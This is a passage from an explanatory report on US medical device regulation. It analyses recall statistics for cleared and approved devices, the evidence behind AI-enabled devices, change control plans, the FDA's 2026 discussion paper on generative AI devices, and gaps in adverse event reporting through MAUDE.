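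Hall's objection can be taken further. Cleared devices make up about 99% of reviewed devices on the market, so if cleared and approved devices were equally likely to have a serious recall, cleared ones would account for about 99% of serious recalls of reviewed devices. In the data of Zuckerman and colleagues, they accounted for 80 out of 101. The data behind the call for reform therefore already suggested that the average approved device was more likely to be recalled than the average cleared one. The data do show where most serious recalls come from, which matters to an agency deciding where to send its inspectors.

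Hall also sorted the 89 recalls by cause. He attributed 46 to problems that arose after release, such as manufacturing mistakes, which no premarket review could have caught. He concluded that regulators should concentrate on makers' quality systems and that more clinical testing would do little. But the other 43, nearly half, had causes that someone could at least in theory have found before sale. Better premarket review could therefore help more than his conclusion suggests, even if much of it would consist of laboratory tests and design checks.

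### Following every device from the start

Dubin and colleagues started with all the devices that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017 and followed each one until its first recall or the end of 2019. Their method accounts for how many devices used each route and how long each had been on sale, and it counts a device with many recalls only once.

| | Cleared | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
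| With at least one recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| With at least one Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Dubin and colleagues found that, among devices not yet recalled, approved devices had their first recall at 2.74 times the rate of cleared devices (95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio, 2.19 to 3.44). For Class I recalls alone, the hazard ratio was 7.30, but the confidence interval was wide (4.39 to 12.13) because only 16 approved devices had such a recall.

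These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Among 10,000 devices in the same proportions, about 9,891 would be cleared and 109 approved. Makers would recall roughly 1,055 of the cleared devices and 29 of the approved ones. Cleared devices would then make up 97% of the recalls, even though an approved device would be more than twice as likely to be recalled.

Approved devices are the ones that can do the most damage, so their recall rate doesn't show that approval makes devices less safe. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards because they are sicker to begin with. A fair test would send similar devices through both clearance and approval, which the law doesn't allow.

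Approved devices also get more attention after sale. The American College of Cardiology's *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices* (2024) reports that, among heart devices with Class I recalls, the FDA had required follow-up studies for half of the approved devices, while none of the cleared ones was under postmarket surveillance. Some of the difference in recall rates may therefore exist because researchers looked for faults in one group that they didn't look for in the other.

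Recall rates also depend on what counts as one device. A significant change to a cleared device needs a new clearance and enters the data as a new device, whereas a supplement to an approval creates no new entry. Dubin and colleagues followed the FDA in treating all versions of an approved device as one, so a single entry may cover dozens of successive designs, any of which could lead to a recall. They suspect that an earlier study by Somberg and colleagues counted supplements separately. That study included nearly 6,000 approved devices and put the chance of a Class I recall at 0.45%, less than a tenth of the figure in the table. Supplements may also add some risk themselves. Research described in Schmitt's *Higher recall risk for PMA-approved devices with supplements* (2023) linked them to a roughly 30% higher risk of recall.

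### Better evidence within the same route

Comparing approved devices with one another avoids some of these problems. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 devices approved from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 35.2% had been subject to a recall that the researchers classed as serious, and 10.4% to a Class I recall. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation* (Craven, 2026) reports that the typical recall came 2.6 years after approval, whereas the main trials had followed patients for a median of six to nine months.

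Devices approved on the basis of better trials seemed less likely to have a Class I recall later. The rate was 33.3% for devices tested in a single group of patients with no comparison group, 12.4% where researchers compared the patients with a group from another time, and 6.3% where they ran a comparison group alongside. These figures are more relevant to the value of premarket evidence than the comparison between routes, because all these devices went through approval. They aren't conclusive, because only 20 devices had a Class I recall and makers may find controlled trials hardest to run for the riskiest products. The researchers found no clear link between recalls and most of the other characteristics they examined, and concluded that premarket evaluation alone is a poor guide to later safety.

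Another of their results shows how hard recall data are to interpret. Serious recalls affected 40.0% of the devices for which the FDA had required a study after approval, and 22.6% of the rest. The FDA may have correctly picked out the riskier devices, or the studies may have uncovered faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. In the second case, the higher rate would be a sign that the follow-up worked.

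Mooghali and colleagues traced 71.7% of the recalls to causes that existed before sale and only 10.6% to later ones, a very different split from Hall's. This must be partly because Hall's recalls mostly involved cleared devices of every kind, while theirs involved approved treatments. Researchers also have to judge whether anyone could have found a fault earlier, so neither split precisely measures what stricter review would prevent.

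### Do faults pass from one device to the next?

Recalls can also help test a narrower criticism of clearance, that a new device may inherit its predicate's faults. Everhart and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k) Clearance*, used a text-reading algorithm to find the predicates cited for 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of the devices (11.4%) had undergone a Class I or Class II recall. The chance of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher (confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8) for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for those whose predicates had none.

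The increase is large, but only 0.8% of the devices, or about 280, had predicates with that many ongoing recalls. Even if those predicates caused all the extra risk, they would account for only about 26 of the 4,007 recalls.

Devices that cited more predicates also had more recalls. That fits the worry about split predicates, where features from different devices interact badly. But Maisel (2011), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, found the same pattern in earlier data and offered a less worrying explanation. Many submissions with a long list of predicates cover several products, such as a set of diagnostic tests, and so have more to recall. In both studies, recalled devices tended to have newer predicates, which supports the FDA's view that an old predicate isn't necessarily a bad one.

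*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023), the study Schmitt reported on, focused on Class I recalls. It found that 44.1% of the recalled devices with known predicates had used a predicate with a Class I recall. That share means little without knowing how often devices without recalls use such predicates, so the researchers also traced newer devices that had used the recalled ones as predicates. Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 newer ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Devices cleared on the basis of a predicate with a Class I recall had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall compared with matched controls (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

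If the predicates caused all of that extra risk, they would explain more than a third of the Class I recalls in the study (0.441 × 5.4/6.4 ≈ 0.37). But some kinds of device are prone to recalls. Infusion pumps and automatic defibrillators made up 28% of the Class I recalls in Hall's data. A new infusion pump will usually cite an older infusion pump, so both may have recalls because pumps are complicated and lives depend on them, rather than because the new one inherited a fault from the old one.

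This can produce a large ratio even when devices inherit nothing from their predicates. Suppose 1,000 pumps each have a 10% chance of a serious recall, and 9,000 other devices each have a 0.5% chance. Every device cites a predicate of its own kind, which had the same chance of a recall, and within each kind a recalled predicate doesn't change a device's risk. About 145 devices will then have a recalled predicate, 100 of them pumps, and their average risk will be 7.1%. The average for devices without a recalled predicate will be 1.4%. The ratio is about five, entirely because pumps are recalled more often than the other devices.

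Matching can remove this effect only if the controls are similar devices, and broad medical specialties are too coarse to ensure that. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that, among devices from a single FDA review panel, makers had recalled 4.1% of lasers and similar equipment, 10.8% of surgical meshes and related grafts, and 14.6% of implants and fixation devices. The last group had only 41 devices.

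The FDA's defence against the two predicate studies was weaker than this one. Herper (2023), in *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, quotes the agency as comparing fewer than 150 recalls in five years with more than 120,000 devices. At the clearance rate that Dubin and colleagues recorded, clearing that many devices would take over 40 years. Dividing five years of recalls by about four decades of devices gives about 0.1%, far below the 0.9% that Dubin and colleagues estimated over nine years on the market.

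A recalled predicate can help reviewers decide which products to examine more closely, even if it doesn't cause problems in the new device. But makers don't have to disclose that a predicate has an ongoing recall, according to the University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*. Everhart proposes that they explain why their own device doesn't share the problem. This would take a maker little work if the fault was eliminated long ago, and it is easier to justify on the present evidence than a ban on such predicates.

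### What a recall rate measures

A fault leads to a recall only if somebody notices it and the maker then acts. As a rough formula,

recall rate = share of devices with a fault × share of those faults that anyone detects × share of detected faults that lead to a recall.

Suppose 10% of the devices in one group are faulty, doctors or inspectors detect 80% of those, and makers recall 90% of the ones detected. The recall rate is 7.2%. In a second group, 20% are faulty, but only 30% of those are detected, and makers recall the same 90% of the ones detected. The second group's recall rate is lower, at 5.4%, even though its devices are twice as likely to be faulty.

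Detecting device problems depends largely on reports from hospitals and makers, which miss many injuries, and on makers being honest. In 2023 an FDA inspector visited a company whose warming blankets had overheated and burned patients. The company had not reported the burns as the law required. GAO reports that the FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024 and that the recall followed in December. Without the inspection, the blankets might not have been recalled. Recall rates could therefore rise if the FDA hired more inspectors, even as devices became safer.

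Some serious problems never enter the recall data. Dubin and colleagues mention Essure, a sterilisation implant that Bayer withdrew from sale without a formal recall, and power morcellators, surgical tools that cut up tissue inside the body and can spread hidden cancer. The FDA issued warnings about morcellators but no recall.

A simple count of recalled devices also gives equal weight to very unequal events, because each recall adds one device to the total. Dhawan and colleagues list a recall of two lasers whose label lacked a danger symbol. They also list a 2019 recall of about four million tissue expanders, which surgeons use in breast reconstruction, because their textured surface was linked to a rare lymphoma.

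Eric Henry, the adviser Schmitt interviewed, suggests looking only at Class I recalls, since makers correct minor problems all the time. That would exclude the laser, but also the ASR hip, whose recall the FDA put in Class II although many patients needed a second operation. Of the 500 orthopaedic recalls in GAO's data, only two were in Class I. A failed hip rarely kills, so counting only Class I recalls will miss most of the harm from artificial joints.

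Recall rates also depend on how long devices have been on the market. Maisel found that 1.6 to 1.9% of cleared devices had a recall in each of the first three years after clearance, and about 1% in years five and six. Because recalls accumulate over several years, a group of new products will look safer than it is. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) covers devices that the FDA selected for faster or more flexible review because they promised better treatment of serious conditions. By mid-2025, 17 of the 160 on the market had been recalled, one of them in a Class I recall. That is a high share for a young programme, but the group mixes cleared and approved devices, so neither rate in Dubin's table is a fair benchmark. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that recalls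 of AI-enabled devices are uncommon but tend to come soon after clearance.

Recall rates are most informative when the devices compared are of the same type and age and have received the same scrutiny. Even then, the rates need to be checked against data from outside the recall system, such as the share of patients who are worse off. Australia's joint registry provided such data for the ASR hip by recording every repeat operation, whether or not the surgeon blamed the implant or the maker admitted a fault.

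## AI-enabled medical devices: clearance, evidence and updates

AI-enabled medical devices include software that marks suspected tumours on a scan and ultrasound systems that measure the heart automatically. Manufacturers derive these devices' behaviour from data and can change it overnight with an update, whereas a hip implant stays the same after it leaves the factory.

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. Lunde (2026) counted 1,357 up to early December 2025. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, so most of their makers did not have to test them on patients before selling them.

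Equivalence is hard to judge for this kind of software. Suppose an old program and a new one each find 90 of 100 tumours. The old one misses mainly small tumours, which a later scan will probably catch, while the new one misses mainly tumours in one group of patients. The new program could do much more harm, even though its average accuracy is the same.

### What makers report about their tests

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind each clearance, but these summaries often leave out basic facts. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) reviewed the summaries for 691 devices. About 47% gave no study design, 96% gave no demographic information about the patients whose data the maker had used, and fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*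 (Windecker et al., 2025) covered 903 devices. It found a clinical performance study for just over half of them, and for about a quarter it found an explicit statement that the maker had done none.

A maker may have given the FDA a study that the summary doesn't mention, so these figures measure only what a hospital can find out before it buys.

Lunde also searched a register of clinical trials and a database of medical papers for evidence on each of the 1,357 devices. Only 34 devices (2.5%) had a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results, and three had research on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search will have missed some studies, because researchers don't have to register every test of diagnostic software and may not use the product's commercial name.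 But even if Lunde missed nine out of ten studies of patient outcomes, only about 2% of the devices would have one.

Not every device needs such a study. If a program only measures the volume of a heart chamber, a comparison with expert measurements may be enough. For a program that is supposed to change what doctors do, accuracy is weaker evidence. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 brain scans show bleeding, and that the software flags 45 of them along with 95 scans that don't. It is right about 90% of the patients with bleeding and 90% of those without. But if radiologists would find 47 of the 50 without the software, and the three they would miss are among the five it misses, no patient benefits. The radiologists also have 95 false alarms to check.

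### Recalls soon after clearance

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 (6.3%). Lin and colleagues found a similar share, 5.8%, in their slightly older group.

Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one recall event, which gave 182 events for the 60 devices. The average was three events per recalled device, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so a few devices must have had many more than three. Those devices weigh heavily in results based on events, such as the finding that 43.4% of events came within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues describe that figure as about double the rate for all cleared devices.

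A share of this kind also depends on how long the devices have been on sale. Many had been on sale for only a year or two, so they could not yet have had a late recall. The study's estimates of how many devices remained free of recalls are more useful because they account for time on the market and count each device once. Maisel's older figures for all types of cleared devices, described in the previous section, provide a rough comparison.

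| Time since clearance | AI devices with a first recall, per year | All cleared devices with a recall, per year (Maisel) |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 3.4% | 1.6–1.9% |
| Second and third years | about 1.6% | 1.6–1.9% |
| Fourth and fifth years | about 0.9% | about 1% in years five and six |

The claim that the early rate doubled therefore seems roughly right, but the excess is confined to the first year and amounts to about 15 of 950 devices. Too little testing before sale could explain the excess, as the study suggests. But hospitals may also notice faults in software sooner than faults in an implant, because they run the software on many patients every day and see the results at once.

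The study also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for the rest (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For devices made by publicly traded companies, the odds were 5.9 times as high as for those made by private companies (2.4 to 14.6). Both figures are adjusted for medical specialty and for whether the device was cleared before 2020.

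That is a coarse adjustment for age. It groups devices cleared in 2020, which had about four years to be recalled, with devices cleared in early 2024, which had less than one. By the study's estimates, 3.4% of devices are recalled within one year and 8.2% within five, a ratio of 2.4. If makers have become better at reporting validation, devices without reported validation will tend to be older, and part of the 2.8 figure will reflect their age. The direction of the result is still plausible, because 109 of the 182 events involved errors of diagnosis or measurement, which a clinical study might catch.

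The figure for public companies is harder to interpret. It would fit a recall rate of about 10% for their devices and 2% for those of private companies, which would mean only about eight recalled devices in the private group. That small number explains the wide interval. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press public companies to launch too early. But public companies also accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units, which suggests that they sell far more of each product, and wide use reveals rare faults. If a fault affects one scan in 100,000, a product that reads 10,000 scans a year has about a 10% chance of showing it that year, while one that reads a million is almost certain to. Without data on how much each device is used, it is impossible to tell whether public companies launch too early or wider use exposes more of their devices' faults.

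Radiology devices have more recalls in general, and adjusting for specialty doesn't fully correct for this. Radiology includes both small programs that sort images and entire scanners with an AI feature, and a scanner can fail in ways unrelated to AI. At least 27 of the events involved physical or biochemical hazards, which are unlikely to come from an algorithm.

About 59% of the events were still unresolved when the study ended, close to the 62% that GAO found for device recalls generally. A maker can send out a software fix quickly, but formally closing a recall seems to take as long as it does for hardware. Lee and colleagues recommend prospective testing, or clearances that lapse if the maker doesn't supply confirming data.

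### Updates agreed in advance

A significant change to a cleared device needs a new clearance, so a company that wants to retrain its software every few months would spend much of its time waiting, or would leave known faults in place to avoid the paperwork. A change control plan addresses this by having the regulator review an update before the company writes it.

The FDA accepted the first plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One was for Caption Guidance, software that helps a nurse or doctor position an ultrasound probe to image the heart. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020 through the De Novo route. In one of the studies behind that decision, eight nurses who were not ultrasound specialists took scans with it, and cardiologists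 judged whether the images were good enough to use.

The steps below follow the FDA's guidance on such plans. The numbers are invented to show how a plan for software like Caption Guidance might work.

1. The maker describes each change it expects to make. It might want to retrain the software on scans of heavier patients, whose hearts are harder to see.
2. It writes a protocol for the change, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests that the new version must pass and the way users will hear about the update. The test here might be that nurses get usable images from at least 95% of patients, and from at least 90% in every weight group.
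3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination, and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If the agency authorises both, the maker has to follow the plan as written.
5. The maker later retrains the software and runs the tests. If the new version reaches 96%, with no weight group below 90%, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. If it reaches only 93%, the plan gives no permission to release it.

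A change control plan can prevent the drift that occurs along a chain of predicates, but only if every version must meet the same standard. If a plan instead let each version be up to one percentage point worse than the one before, the share of usable images could fall from 95% to 85% after ten updates without breaking any rule. Congress guarded against a similar problem between products. When a company cites a device with a change control plan as its predicate, it has to use the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker updated later.

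A plan can't cover a new intended use, so the maker of Caption Guidance could not use one to turn the software into a tool that diagnoses heart disease. A plan also doesn't make up for weak evidence about the first version. The FDA doesn't see the test results before each release, so it depends on the maker to run the tests honestly and on inspections to check that it did.

The device can also get worse without any update. A hospital may buy different scanners or start to treat different patients, and the software may then make more mistakes even though its code is the same. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA's quality rules require new checks after release when the maker changes the design, so this kind of decline does not trigger them.

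Plans may also make recall data harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues could count a software update only if the maker had labelled it a recall. If a maker fixes a fault in a routine update under its plan, the fix may not appear in the database unless the maker also reports it as a correction.

### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

A change control plan works best when the maker can say in advance what the device will do and how to test it. That is difficult with generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as text or images. The same question can lead to different answers, some of which may be convincing but false.

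The health department's spokesperson said in September that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites a product that seems to contradict this. UpDoc's software, cleared in December 2025, uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps makers through FDA review, describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the FDA may not count it as a generative device.

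On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper proposes no change in policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas.

The FDA wants to judge each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts. Functions at the lowest level give information without pointing to any action, such as a score for heart attack risk. Those at the next level direct the user towards an action, those at the third act under a clinician's supervision, and those at the highest act alone. The second scale is how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output.

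| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The software gives advice | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | How to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin |
| The software acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Makers could not lower a device's position just by wording its advice carefully. Hall Render's *FDA seeks input on the future of GenAI enabled medical device oversight* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should" or tells users to talk to their doctor. The agency would also judge a chatbot on realistic whole conversations, because an exchange that starts with general information can end with instructions. It would count both missing a real emergency and sending every patient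 to the emergency department as failures.

The FDA bases its approach to testing before sale partly on how doctors qualify. The first stage, benchmarking, resembles an exam. The maker would test the finished product, including the language model and everything built around it, on up to ten kinds of ability. These include medical knowledge, recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty, resisting attempts to persuade the software to exceed its limits, and working equally well for different groups of patients. A separate item for agents covers detecting when a tool has failed and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step.

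Exam results can mislead if the questions were in the model's training data, and the FDA lists this among the problems with public benchmarks. The second stage therefore resembles supervised practice. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the options, which range from running the software on old patient records to a randomised trial. Shadow deployment falls between these: the software runs on current patients, but its output isn't used in their care. This finds errors cheaply, but it can't show whether doctors would have noticed them or would have trusted the software too much.

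Lenz sees little in either stage that is new to device makers, and thinks the FDA has skipped the more basic question of how to specify what a product must do when its answers vary. A test needs a pass mark, which should come from that specification. Covington adds that it is unclear how the two scales relate to the three legal classes of device, and that the FDA doesn't describe how closely it would examine devices in each part of the grid.

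### Trading tests before sale for monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative device before sale if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. Innolitics argues for this exchange. A study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring continues as the product and its users change, and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Makers would also save money before they had any revenue. (That would help Innolitics' clients, although the point about changing products is a good one.)

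Crowell says a device's maker could monitor it by repeating the original benchmarks at intervals, asking clinicians to review a sample of real outputs, or watching for gradual changes in the data and in performance. Repeating the benchmarks may show that the model has changed, but it can't show that the patients have. Reviewing real outputs can show both kinds of change, but only through errors that are fairly common.

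Suppose clinicians review 500 outputs a month, the normal error rate is 1%, and the maker investigates whenever clinicians find ten or more errors in a month. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the review has about a 54% chance of triggering an investigation each month, so it will probably catch the decline within a few months. The chance of a false alarm in a normal month is about 3%. But a dangerous error that affects one output in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing in a month's sample. For such errors, regulators would have to rely on targeted tests before sale or on reports from users, which also have serious weaknesses.

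Replacing some testing with monitoring is therefore reasonable for a device whose likely errors are frequent, visible and reversible, such as a program that drafts reports for a radiologist to correct. It is much less reasonable for a device that adjusts insulin doses by itself. Monitoring could replace some testing for devices near the bottom of the FDA's grid, but should be added to testing for those near the top.

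Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it. Earlier guidance on PMA and De Novo applications already allowed companies to settle remaining questions about effectiveness with data gathered after sale, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. The agency is trying something similar on a small scale, however. MedTech Dive reports that its TEMPO pilot programme exempts some digital products from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

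Many makers will build their devices on a language model from another company, which may change the model without telling them. A device can then behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing, and a change control plan is of little use for changes the maker doesn't know about. The FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could help. It also suggests that model developers voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any use, so the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe. The scheme's weakness is that it is voluntary. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose, and a device maker with one small contract can hardly force them to.

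### What makers, hospitals and patients want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, supports using the two scales to guide how much evidence a maker should provide, but objects to using them as an unofficial new classification that decides which route a device must take. It also fears that with sharp boundaries on the grid, a maker could design a product to fall just below a line rather than to be safe. It proposes clear criteria with worked examples, which would also make it harder for two makers to describe the same product differently.

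The FDA may treat software for patients as riskier because patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong. The Chamber replies that who uses the software matters less than what happens between its output and the treatment. This argument is convincing for software that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment, where a doctor will see the result, but not for software whose advice a patient follows at home before a doctor sees it.

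Hospitals and doctors are more concerned about who is responsible for mistakes. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing them want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance because, they say, the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This is surely true of the model itself, but a fall in performance may come from a hospital's own patients or equipment, and the maker can see it only if the hospital shares its data. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but that this is "not always happening". Owens also said that large academic hospitals examine AI tools closely themselves. Smaller hospitals are less likely to have the staff to do this.

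Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, including those not marketed for health. This goes beyond the discussion paper, which concerns medical devices and doesn't settle which generative products count as devices. Makers can respond to strict device rules by keeping their products outside them. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools now in use avoid functions that would bring them under FDA review. Dexcom, for example, added generative AI to an over-the-counter glucose sensor in 2024 to give wellness advice, and said it needed no submission. If regulators raise the standard for devices without settling which products count as devices, they could push some patients towards products that nobody has reviewed.

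Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy case by case, through decisions such as its Caption Guidance decision.

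## How injuries and malfunctions are reported after sale

Monitoring can make up for light testing before sale only if someone who can act on failures learns of them. In the United States, the FDA learns of medical device failures mainly through adverse event reports, which are notices that a device malfunctioned or may have caused or contributed to harm. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

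### From the operating room to the database

In June 2019 surgeons gave Arvid Herrman, a Wisconsin farmer with severe heart failure, a mechanical heart pump called HeartMate 3. The pump did not seal properly, and Herrman had several strokes and died. KFF Health News' *Patients Facing Death Are Opting for a Lifesaving Heart Device* describes how the case was reported. A representative of the pump's maker, Thoratec, was in the operating room, so the company knew about the problem at once. It reported the injury to the FDA within 30 days, as federal rules require.

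| Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death | The FDA and the maker | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury | The maker | 10 working days |
| Maker | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again | The FDA | 30 days |
| Maker | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | The FDA | 5 working days |

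Doctors and patients may also report injuries and malfunctions, but they don't have to. Hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, even if it could kill someone the next time it happens.

The maker then investigates and sends the FDA follow-up reports. Thoratec confirmed that a locking arm on Herrman's pump was bent. After at least three follow-up reports, it still said it could not determine whether the pump had caused his death. But in a medical journal in 2020, his surgeon and two colleagues at the Mayo Clinic attributed the air bubbles in his blood and the damage to his brain to the lack of a tight seal. Thoratec denied liability and later settled the family's lawsuit. The FDA looks for patterns across reports but doesn't normally rule on the cause of a single death, so the account in MAUDE is mainly the maker's.

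### Events that never become reports

Some events go unreported because nobody suspects the device. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the reasons for missing reports, along with staff who don't know how to report and workplaces where nobody reports. Errors by AI software are particularly easy to miss. If a program overlooks a tumour, another hospital may find it a year later without anyone rechecking the first scan.

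Larry Kessler, a former director in the FDA's device office, told KFF Health News that hospitals may also withhold details because they fear lawsuits. In 1986 the GAO estimated that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, but the duty still depends on somebody recognising that a device contributed.

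Makers also screen events before reporting them. A company doesn't have to file a report if it concludes that its device did not cause or contribute to the harm, so the party with the most to lose is the first to judge whether the device was at fault. FDA inspectors noted that Thoratec had received 8,115 complaints about the HeartMate 3 in the year before October 2020. Its parent company, Abbott, did not answer when KFF Health News asked how many led to reports. The inspectors found nothing wrong with how Thoratec handled complaints, although a 2017 inspection had found it behind schedule with its reports.

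### A million incidents outside public view

For almost two decades, the FDA also kept many of the reports it did receive out of MAUDE. In the late 1990s, about 15 FDA staff were reading thousands of device reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Kessler proposed that makers of devices with well-known problems send a spreadsheet of injuries and malfunctions every three, six or twelve months instead of individual reports. Manufacturers still had to report each death individually, and those reports went into MAUDE. The programme began in 2000 with a few devices, which were listed publicly.

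KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into a hidden FDA database since 2016. The database had covered about 100 devices, but the FDA would not provide a complete list. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions.

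After a stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski looked in MAUDE and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Even Robert Califf, who was the FDA's deputy commissioner and then its commissioner between 2015 and 2017, had never heard of the programme. Neither had the device experts at ECRI, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on safety.

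The FDA replied that the summaries let it review events more efficiently without losing information. That is a fair defence of the summaries, since reviewers could still look for new problems or sudden increases, but it doesn't explain why surgeons choosing a stapler couldn't see the same figures. The agency ended most of the exemptions in 2017 and released 5.7 million of the hidden reports in June 2019, after the investigation appeared.

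Counting entries in MAUDE can still mislead, because one entry can cover many events. Makers of more than 5,600 types of device are allowed to summarise malfunctions in public reports. Under a separate exemption for claims made in lawsuits, a maker of pelvic mesh could file one "injury" report and attach a spreadsheet listing as many as 1,175 injuries.

### More than 4,500 deaths and no rate

The HeartMate 3 presents the opposite difficulty, because the public database holds so many reported deaths. KFF Health News counted more than 4,500 reports since August 2017 in which the pump may have caused or contributed to a death. In nearly 90% of them, Thoratec said it had found no problem with the device or its use.

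The maker could be right nearly every time. Doctors reserve the pump for people who are close to death, and Abbott points out that these patients have many other illnesses. Intermacs, a private registry of heart pump patients, has recorded 12,000 to 14,000 HeartMate 3 implants since 2017. Assuming about 13,000 implants, there is roughly one death report for every three patients. Recipients have a better than even chance of living five years, but many still die within that time, so thousands of deaths could accumulate even if no pump ever failed.

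But a real fault could easily go unnoticed among so many deaths. A fatal defect in one pump in 200 would account for about 65 deaths, or 1.4% of the reports. Madris Kinard, a former FDA official whose company sells device data, regards the death reports as a warning that the FDA should investigate. James Kirklin, the surgeon who first led Intermacs, agrees that many deaths call for investigation, but objects that MAUDE omits the number of patients and the time since their operations. The FDA maintains that the pump's benefits outweigh its risks for patients with few alternatives. The registry is better evidence for that view than the maker's own findings, because it also records the patients who survived.

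### What the reports show about AI

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of how MAUDE works for AI devices. Its final dataset covers 823 cleared devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, though the abstract gives the number of devices as about 950. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a glucose monitor used with a smartphone, account for 594 of the reports (63%). These products may be unusually faulty or popular, or their makers may be unusually careful about reporting.

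None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. These details matter because an AI system that works well in one hospital may fail in another.

The labels on the reports were also unreliable. Only two reports were labelled "death", both about the glucose monitor, and in neither did the family blame the device. A report of a false negative from software that assesses blood flow to the heart was labelled an injury, although the maker traced the mistake to a human analyst. The only two reports on a system for monitoring patients remotely were labelled malfunctions, although in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert, which could have killed somebody.

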